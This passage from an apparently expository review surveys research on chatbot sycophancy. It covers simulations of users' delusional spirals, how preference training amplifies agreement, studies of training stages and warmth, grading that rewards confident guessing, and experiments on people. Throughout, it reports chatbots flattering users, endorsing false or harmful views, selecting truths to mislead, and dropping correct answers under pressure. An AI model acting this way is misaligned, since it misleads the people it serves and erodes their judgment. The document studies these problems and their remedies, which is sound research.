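The other remedy is to tell people about sycophancy. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose spirals the press has reported in detail, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling. Chandra and colleagues asked whether poor reasoning alone explained why they continued.

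The warned user knows both reply rules but not the value of π. She starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each message she revises her beliefs about π and about vaccines together. If she knew π was 0.5, an agreeing reply should multiply her odds by only 1.14 instead of 1.5, since a flatterer might have sent it anyway. She would then need 35 agreeing replies, rather than 12, to go from even odds to 99% confidence. A reply that contradicts her should keep its full weight, because an inventing sycophant never contradicts the user.

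The warning makes spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy (π). With a chatbot that makes things up, however, they remain significantly more frequent than the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate falls, because such constant agreement shows the user that the chatbot is sycophantic.

Oddly, when the two remedies are combined, the chatbot that only selects truths misleads the warned user more than the one that invents claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect, and the table supports this. A user who voices the falsehood must distinguish 64% agreement from 40%, which takes many more rounds than distinguishing 100% from 40%. Occasional contradictions also make the factual sycophant look honest. The rate of spirals was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards.

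### How badly can a warned user be misled?

Chandra and colleagues compare the warned user's position to Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. In their example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report an investigation's findings honestly, but he can choose its design. He picks one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows the design, so she works out that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts all 60. She would have convicted 30 if the investigation had revealed exactly who was guilty.

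The comparison is good, but it is also reassuring. The prosecutor gets so many innocent people convicted because the judge's standard is low. If she required 99% certainty, no investigation he designed could convict more than one innocent person for every 99 guilty ones. Delusional spirals have a 99% threshold, so the same limit should apply to them.

If the user's initial beliefs about the chatbot's sycophancy rate, π, are correct, then when vaccines are safe, her chance of spiraling into 99% confidence that they are dangerous is at most about 1%, averaged over π. To see why, suppose she has many conversations with chatbots whose sycophancy rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as she assumes. Vaccines are dangerous in half of the conversations and safe in the other half. Suppose each one stops when she first becomes 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous. Because her assumptions are correct,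 she is right in at least 99% of the conversations that stop, so there is at most one false certainty for every 99 true ones. The number of true certainties can't exceed the number of conversations in which vaccines are dangerous, which equals the number in which they are safe. False certainties therefore occur in at most 1/99 of the conversations in which vaccines are safe.

This limit holds for conversations of any length and for both kinds of sycophant, although individual values of π can exceed it if others fall below it. Chandra and colleagues' graphs are consistent with the limit, because their vertical scale runs to 60% for the naive user but only to 1.5% for the warned user.

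The limit considerably weakens the headline. "Ideal Bayesians" in the title covers two very different users. Both reason perfectly, but the first falsely assumes that nobody is flattering her, and she can spiral half the time. The second has a correct picture of the chatbot, and her average risk is about 1% at worst. The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, fits the first user much better than the second, and the evidence for both comes from simulations, not a formal proof.

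Chandra and colleagues point out that small rates matter at scale, quoting the remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. But an impartial chatbot would also mislead some of those users, through bad luck with the headlines. Only the excess over this baseline can be attributed to sycophancy, and for warned users that excess is at most about one percentage point.

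The limit weakens if the user's assumptions are wrong. Suppose that real chatbots all had sycophancy rates between 0.5 and 0.7, but she considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The argument would then guarantee only that her risk is below 5/99, or about 5%. In the extreme case of the naive user, it guarantees nothing, because she is certain that π is zero and no amount of flattery can change her mind. In this model, good reasoning does little to protect users unless they also have an accurate view of the chatbot, or calibrated trust.

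### Over-trust when nobody is flattering

Spirals nearly disappear when π = 0, which seems to support the view that the problem is fixable. In the model, the harm comes from a property of the chatbot that a developer could in principle change, and explaining it doesn't require a hidden partner or a mysterious effect of dialogue.

But the result at π = 0 also assumes that the user gives an impartial message exactly the weight it deserves. If fluent, confident wording leads her to double her odds after every message instead of multiplying them by 1.5, she needs to see only seven more messages for the falsehood than for the truth. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^7, or about 6%, so over-trust makes the spiral nearly eight times as likely as before, without any sycophancy.

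Chandra and colleagues' simulations therefore can't settle the dispute with Brosnahan and Lipińska and others who blame dialogue itself. A warm persona or apparent understanding would affect how much weight the user gives each message, and the simulations hold that weight fixed. They do show that spirals can occur even if dialogue has no special power. Finding out whether it has any would require measuring how much weight real people give a chatbot's messages.

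### Two language models talking to each other

Dohnány and colleagues do include the biases. In their 2026 article for *Nature Mental Health*, they call the mutual reinforcement of user and chatbot "bidirectional belief amplification". After the chatbot validates a belief, the user states it more strongly, and the chatbot bases its next reply partly on that stronger statement.

The test used one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play the user and another to play the chatbot. Each of the 300 conversations lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbot took one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

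Dohnány and colleagues then checked whether paranoia in one speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, after controlling for the other speaker's earlier paranoia. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.37 from chatbot to user and 0.45 from user to chatbot. This shows the mutual influence that the theory requires, but mutual influence need not produce a spiral, because two speakers can also pull each other towards a moderate position.

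A more basic difficulty is that GPT-4o-mini wrote both the user's and the chatbot's lines and graded them, so any tendency it has to go along with the tone of a conversation would affect all three. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and claim only that the chatbot adapts to paranoia in unhelpful ways. That reading is reasonable, but it describes an old model following instructions to play a persona.

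Chandra and colleagues model the user explicitly but simulate a very simple chatbot, while Dohnány and colleagues use a real chatbot but have no explicit theory of the user. The simple chatbot remembers nothing and bases each reply on the user's latest opinion and the day's headlines. Its lack of memory may be a serious omission, because when Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of four influences to real chat logs, the strongest was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot drops the falsehood as soon as the user does, but a chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier statements could lead the user back to it.

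### Whether real people update like this

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) propose a slightly different model and test it on people. Their chatbot produces examples that would be typical if the user's theory were true, rather than selecting or inventing reports about a yes-or-no fact. The user takes these examples for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples leave users' beliefs unchanged on average, while each user grows more confident in the theory she happened to propose. If the surveyor at first gave his lottery theory a 20% chance, then about 20% of a large group of people like him would end up convinced of it, so the group's average confidence would still be about 20%.

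The experiment was a guessing game with 557 participants. Each saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds they stated a theory and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and between rounds a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another example. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12 from a chatbot told to confirm the theory, or 2-8-14 from one told to contradict it. All the examples in these two conditions satisfied the real rule, so the confirming chatbot was what Chandra and colleagues call a factual sycophant.

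Confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and fell by 57 points when the examples were random sequences of even numbers. Only 8% of participants found the rule with the confirming chatbot, compared with 30% who saw random examples. Participants did about as badly with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about which examples to choose, with 6% finding the rule and confidence rising by 5 points.

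This is good evidence that selected truths can make people surer of a wrong idea, as both models predict. It is weaker evidence for the spiral, because the median participant spent about five minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake, and 5 to 10 points is far from 99% confidence in something outlandish. The large fall in confidence with random examples suggests that people readily give up a theory when they see evidence against it, at least if they aren't attached to it.

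Chandra and colleagues' Bayesian model fits real spirals badly in one respect, because real users often hold on to their beliefs more firmly than the simulated user does. However certain she becomes, enough contrary messages in a row will always bring her back to even odds. Her beliefs are never fixed, so strictly speaking the model describes misplaced confidence, not delusion. The warned user in the simulation also always discounts flattery, whereas the studies that Chandra and colleagues cite show that some people who notice a chatbot flattering them become more sceptical, while others accept the flattery or even welcome it.

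For these reasons, Chandra and colleagues' suggestion that the ideal user marks an upper limit on human robustness is doubtful. For example, a stubborn person who ignores everything a chatbot tells him never spirals, even though he reasons badly.

The simulated user has no source of information besides the chatbot. If she also saw one independent headline for every chatbot reply, the sycophancy rate at which a false belief sustains itself would double, from one in six to one in three. If the chatbot flattered her in every reply, she would need more than five headlines per reply to keep a false belief from sustaining itself. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) makes a similar change by placing users in a network, and examines whether a few well-connected people who know about the problem could stop false beliefs from spreading.

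### What value π has, and whether it can reach zero

Chandra and colleagues take a rough value of 50 to 70% for π, the rate of sycophancy, from a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that the study found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but that the models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 15%. Either figure could be used for π, depending on whether agreement counts as sycophantic when it happens to be right. It does count in the simulation, where sycophancy depends on why the chatbot chose the reply, but that reason can't be determined by testing answers alone. Companies have also since replaced the models used in the study.

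The experimenter sets π in advance, so the simulations can't show that a developer could reduce it to zero in a real chatbot without making the chatbot less useful. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a follow-up by Gallacher in which sycophancy depends on how satisfied the user is. This feedback speeds up the spiral, and a chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone setting it to be. If real products adapt to their users like this, lowering π once would not be enough, because satisfied users would raise it again.

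## How training on human preferences produces agreement, and how it can be corrected

In the simulations of delusional spirals, the experimenters chose how often the chatbot flattered the user, but in a real chatbot that rate results from training. The usual explanation is that raters prefer responses that agree with them.

Sharma and colleagues provided the evidence for this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in commercial assistants and examined the human comparisons used in preference training. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This correlation in the training data does not explain how the preference changes the model, or why the change should grow as training continues.

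### What training does to the answers

Shapira and colleagues supply the missing mechanism. In their account, preference training adjusts the probabilities of a model's possible answers so as to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model.

The reward, r, is the reward model's score for an answer. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

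Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers. The reward model scores agreeing answers 1 and correcting answers 0, and β is 1. The agreeing answers then have a weight of 0.30 × 2.718, or about 0.82, against 0.70 for the correcting ones, so training raises agreement to about 54%. With β at 2, it would reach 76%. In this example, training increases the frequency of answers the model already gave, rather than teaching it new flattery.

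Training increases agreement with a false claim if and only if agreeing has a positive covariance with exp(βr) among the starting model's answers, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. When training is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. When training is strong, average scores may not predict the change, because the exponential gives a few very high scores enormous weight. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the hundredth scores 10, so agreeing answers score lower on average. If 30% of the starting model's answers agree, weak training (β = 0.1) lowers agreement to 28%, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 97%.

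The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the score gap in the first example would have raised that to 2.7%. A model that already gives the right answer with high probability has little agreement for training to amplify.

### How raters' bias gets into the score

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, on the assumption that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. Under the standard formula, a gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The reward model in the example could therefore have come from raters who chose the agreeing answer that often.

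Only pairs with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer can create this gap. Shapira and colleagues convert raters' preferences on these pairs into log-odds and average them. If the average is positive and the reward model can fit the raters' choices accurately, the reward favours agreement. This differs from counting votes. If raters preferred the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative and the reward would favour correction.

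Raters might lean towards agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. The conjecture is worth testing because a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects exactly this kind of rating. OpenAI also said that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

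### What reward models favour in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

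They then tested whether this lean towards agreement predicts behaviour. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward score. They repeated this with increasingly large samples, which is an easy way to optimise harder for the reward. As the samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

The same procedure made the model more or less sycophantic, depending on the scores that raters' choices had produced. This is the paper's most important result for the dispute about whether over-trust is inherent, because it shows that preference training does not necessarily produce agreement. On most of the tested prompts, the training pushed the model away from agreeing. But a fully preference-trained version of the model was still more sycophantic overall than its starting point, so a push toward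 agreement on a minority of prompts can outweigh the opposite push on the rest.

### The agreement penalty

The correction follows from the formula. In the worked example, subtracting 1 from the score of every agreeing answer gives the two kinds of answer equal scores, and agreement returns to 30% at any value of β. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty for the general case and prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the penalised model is the closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced.

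"Closest" here means closest in probabilities. Nobody has measured how much the penalty reduces usefulness, and Shapira and colleagues leave that to future work. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy, so the basic idea works in experiments as well as in theory.

The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is a harder problem. Users often imply a view without stating it, and a model can endorse a view through the facts it includes. Training against a flawed detector rewards whatever agreement the detector misses. The penalty also applies only where the user's view is false, so someone has to know that it is false, which is easy for a trivia question. For the surveyor's lottery formula, the detector would have to recognise that tabulating more draws for him amounts to agreeing with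 him.

Even a perfect penalty would only return the model to its starting level of agreement with a falsehood, which is 30% in the example and still high.

### How much agreement is there before preference training

Several papers from 2026 measure that starting level, using models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The stages are pretraining on ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning (training on example conversations), and preference training. In these models, the last stage is usually direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a similar method, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

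In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three such models. The tests measure how often a model drops a correct answer when the user argues back, how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and how often it validates the user excessively in personal advice and similar exchanges. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers before and after preference training.

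| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 53 → 48 | 61 → 64 | 51 → 45 |
| Agrees with an opinion | 92 → 92 | 80 → 82 | 85 → 92 |
| Validates the user | 77 → 74 | 84 → 88 | 75 → 74 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by about four points on average. If these models are typical, penalizing agreement at that stage would change little. But developers often have stronger chatbots write the example conversations, and those chatbots have had preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that raters' approval could have influenced the models through these conversations.

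Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development. They attributed a moral verdict to the model and had the user contradict it. Most lines yielded to the user before any fine-tuning on conversations. Later training changed how much they yielded by a median of 11 percentage points, up in some lines and down in others. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra yielding caused by a contrary opinion rose from 24 to 59 points during late pretraining, shortly after the developers added instruction-style text.

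Part of the disagreement about origins comes from treating two behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated them using multiple-choice questions. When a prompt already contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every model shifted towards B, including those that had only been pretrained. Mentioning that B was one of the options had between a third and three quarters of the effect of the user insisting on B, so much of that shift isn't deference.

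By contrast, giving way in conversation, which is closer to what happened to the surveyor, comes from the later stages of training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often. When the reply named a wrong alternative, the fine-tuned models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The tendency to give way was already present after supervised fine-tuning, however, and in Tülu 3, DPO then reduced it.

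Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the rate at which OLMo 3 7B dropped correct answers rose from 12% to 32% during preference training with DPO. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only three points in the same model, from a much higher starting rate. The users in Yang's test argued with reasons and citations, while those in Blank and Ying's mostly just objected. The stronger arguments may have overturned most of the answers that could be overturned even before DPO, leaving little room for a rise.

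Blank and colleagues trace OLMo 3's sycophancy to its preference data. Much of that data paired answers from two other models, with the large model's answer always marked as better and the small model's as worse. The large model happened to be over 22 times as likely to give in to pushback. Training on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers marked the small model's answers as better instead, the rate fell to 0.6%.

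Yet the preferred answers showed no more agreement with users than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was labelled the better answer just 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' account of biased raters doesn't fit this result, and no human raters chose between these answers. The reweighting mechanism may still apply, because training rewarded whatever made an answer resemble the large model's. Either way, whether training increased or reduced agreement again depended on the data. This is hard to correct because there were no sycophantic examples to delete, and removing 60,000 suspicious pairs made little difference. Blank and colleagues instead recommend using models that are about equally sycophantic to supply the better and worse answers.

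### Training for warmth

Developers also train models to be friendly, which might make them agree with users more even if nobody rewards agreement. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content. They fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations, then compared it with the original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

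The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions, the largest increase. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the damage. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

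Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the comparison lacked a version trained on the same conversations with their original replies. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters this way, using almost ten times as many conversations, and these often did as badly as the warm versions. On common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the warm replies or the original ones. They conclude that the main cause of the decline is a mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests.

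That is a good explanation for their own models, but it doesn't explain why cold training left the larger models unharmed. Small models given a lot of extra training may forget more. Shi and colleagues also couldn't have detected much extra sycophancy, because their untrained Llama already agreed with users on about 96% of the opinion questions.

Their other experiment is a better test of whether a warmer model must be less accurate. They trained models on smaller sets of examples chosen to match the tests. The replies were either warm throughout or adapted to the subject, which meant direct for mathematics, firm against false claims, and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm versions scored 7 to 29 points lower than the adaptive ones in all three model families. On several other tests, the difference was small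 or the uniformly warm versions scored higher.

The trade-off seems real when a chatbot is warm in every reply, but at least partly avoidable when it is warm only where that is appropriate. A chatbot can, in principle, kindly tell a sad user that the Earth is round. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suspect that models learned the trade-off from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Their conclusion also became more cautious before publication. The preprint was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), while the published title says only that this can happen.

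### Grading that rewards guessing

None of this explains errors like the tenant's thirty days, which did not come from agreement.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for confident errors of this kind, which researchers call hallucinations. The explanation starts with pretraining. A model learns grammar from many repetitions, but a detail that occurs only once in its training text provides no pattern to learn. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), derives that errors on such facts are unavoidable even if the training text contains no mistakes.

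Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual tests discourage this. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. The first guesses on the other 30 and averages 77.5 right answers and 22.5 wrong ones. The second answers "I don't know" to all 30. A test that counts only right answers scores the guesser higher, by 77.5 to 70. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would lower the guesser's score to 55 and leave the other model's at 70.

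*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, among them GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues want to change how such established tests are scored, because adding another test for honesty would leave the incentive to guess in place. Part of the problem is therefore a scoring convention, but it may be hard to change, since a developer that trains its model to abstain when uncertain falls in the rankings until the others do the same.

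A stronger claim is that hallucination is unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible, because the proof counts any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination and does not establish how often mismatches occur or whether the model must sound confident.

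To abstain usefully, a model must recognise when it is uncertain. Some evidence suggests that models can do this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably good at estimating their chances of answering multiple-choice questions correctly. Later training appears to weaken this ability. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, finished models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their actual accuracy. Such overconfidence could lead users who judge an answer by how sure it sounds to trust it too much.

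### Training models to hold their ground

Researchers have also tried to train sycophancy out directly. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the reward into five parts: resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the supplied context, consistency, avoidance of needless agreement, and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. It also fell by up to 17 points on prompts that suggest an answer in advance, a form of pressure not included in the training.

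A model also needs to be able to change its answer, because users are sometimes right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user merely objects, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when shown real evidence. They trained four small open models to resist objections. On a fact-checking task, the training made Llama-3.1-8B drop correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also made the model about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given a passage that supported the right one.

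On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made the same model both more resistant to objections and more responsive to evidence. But three of the four models, as they learned to resist objections, became somewhat less likely to update on evidence on three of the four datasets. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely given in before the training and gave in more often afterward. Ma and colleagues found that giving in and updating rely on many of the same components inside a model, so suppressing one tends to disturb the other.

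Training on both skills together helped. On the fact-checking task, Llama-3.1-8B still gave in 26 points less often, and it used evidence slightly better. But some conflict between the two skills remained in every model, and Qwen3-8B improved on both skills for only one dataset.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a different technique, which artificially activates a sycophancy-related feature inside the model during fine-tuning and then removes it. Moderate doses made the model less sycophantic afterwards, while strong doses could degrade its output. The less sycophantic models were not consistently better at refusing harmful requests, so developers cannot assume that reducing sycophancy will also improve refusals.

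## Experiments that make the chatbot more or less agreeable

Training can make a model more or less likely to agree with its users. To measure how much this affects users, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in agreeableness and compare what the participants believe afterwards. Most of these experiments use a single model and change only its hidden instructions.

### How often chatbots side with the user

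The most prominent study is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Before experimenting on people, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, and 2,000 Reddit posts describing quarrels in which, according to readers' votes, the poster was in the wrong.

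The models endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the requests for advice, more than twice as often as human advisers, who endorsed it in 39%. The models are reported to have endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this 49% is a difference in percentage points. (The journal article gives the difference as 49% in its summary and 48% in its results, while the 2025 preprint has 50% and 47%.) The models also sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

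These rates count only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the models usually avoided giving a verdict. For a typical model, the rates cover 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts.

Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment in the same journal, questioned the comparison with humans. People flatter each other too, Meng pointed out, so highly rated online comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to ordinary social life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the chatbot's role. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because users often see a chatbot as a neutral outsider, and the result also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether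 friends would side with the user less often than chatbots do. Friends might well be just as partial, but people generally know that about their friends.

### Effects on people in a quarrel

The three experiments had 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised "their" behaviour. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone between warm and human-like and neutral and machine-like. The second varied the stated source, so that half the participants thought a person had written the reply. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The preprint contained only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people, and the journal article added the second.

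The table shows how far the agreeing reply or chatbot moved people's ratings, compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
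| The adviser is competent | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| The adviser has integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's view of the quarrel were much smaller in the live chat, where they knew the other person and had their own memories to draw on. Even so, people who received agreement from the chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those who received criticism. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

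The second experiment nearly tests Brosnahan and Lipińska's claim that a machine's objections carry little weight because the machine has nothing at stake. People trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it, especially its integrity, which they rated 1.09 points higher. But the supposed source had no significant effect on how much the reply swayed them. This counts against the claim, though only for people reading one reply about somebody else's quarrel. It also shows that people can be influenced by an adviser they say they trust less, so trust questionnaires may miss some of a chatbot's influence.

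Tone made no significant difference to people's judgments either. Morrin and colleagues expected persona to be one of the more powerful settings, but a persona may need more than one message to have an effect.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The gap between the two groups could therefore have arisen because agreement made people surer of themselves, criticism made them less sure, or both. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* noted the brief interactions as another limit.

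A longer trial addresses both points. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks about personal matters, mostly things it might be unwise to do, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral chatbot's replies went through the model a second time to remove validating language.

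People with the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly surer than people with the neutral one. This suggests that much of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from criticism lowering people's confidence. Certainty also didn't build up over the three weeks, as it would in a delusional spiral. However, a spiral had little chance to develop in this trial. The chatbot forgot everything between sessions, so participants couldn't build on earlier conversations as the surveyor did with his lottery theory, and they had to choose from a list of 16 topics.

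The trial did find a change in how people saw their friends and family. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with real-life social contact (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. These effects are small, but they matter for spirals because the surveyor's brother could help only if the surveyor still wanted to talk to him.

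### Agreement compared with no chatbot

Comparing two chatbots can't show whether people would be better off with neither. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had about 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or what tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to the decision. If a chatbot's agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those leaning opposite ways should end up further apart.

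The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The chatbot also slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. A version instructed to make users feel confident in their leaning produced less convergence, but it still did not leave the groups significantly further apart than they were without a chatbot.

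One explanation is that a biased adviser can still be informative. If 38% of the considerations go against the user's leaning, a user who hadn't thought of any of them learns something. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, much as the warned user did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less.

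This is the best evidence that ordinary chatbots do not simply entrench whatever their users think. But the decisions were new to the participants, who had little reason to care about their first impressions, and the chatbot had useful information about tax schedules and economic games. It would have much less information about a user's quarrel with her sister. Still, Rathje and colleagues found something similar on topics people do care about, such as gun control and abortion. Their three experiments, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, compared chatbots told to validate or challenge users with an unprompted one. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, but the instructed ones sometimes did.

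### When users don't notice

Users can discount flattery only if they recognise it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Students closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one with the less sycophantic chatbot, and 5% with the highly sycophantic one.

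The students asked the two chatbots a similar number of questions that contained a misconception, and relied on both to a similar extent. But overreliance occurred in 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked about a fault that did not exist, received code to fix it, then spent several rounds trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

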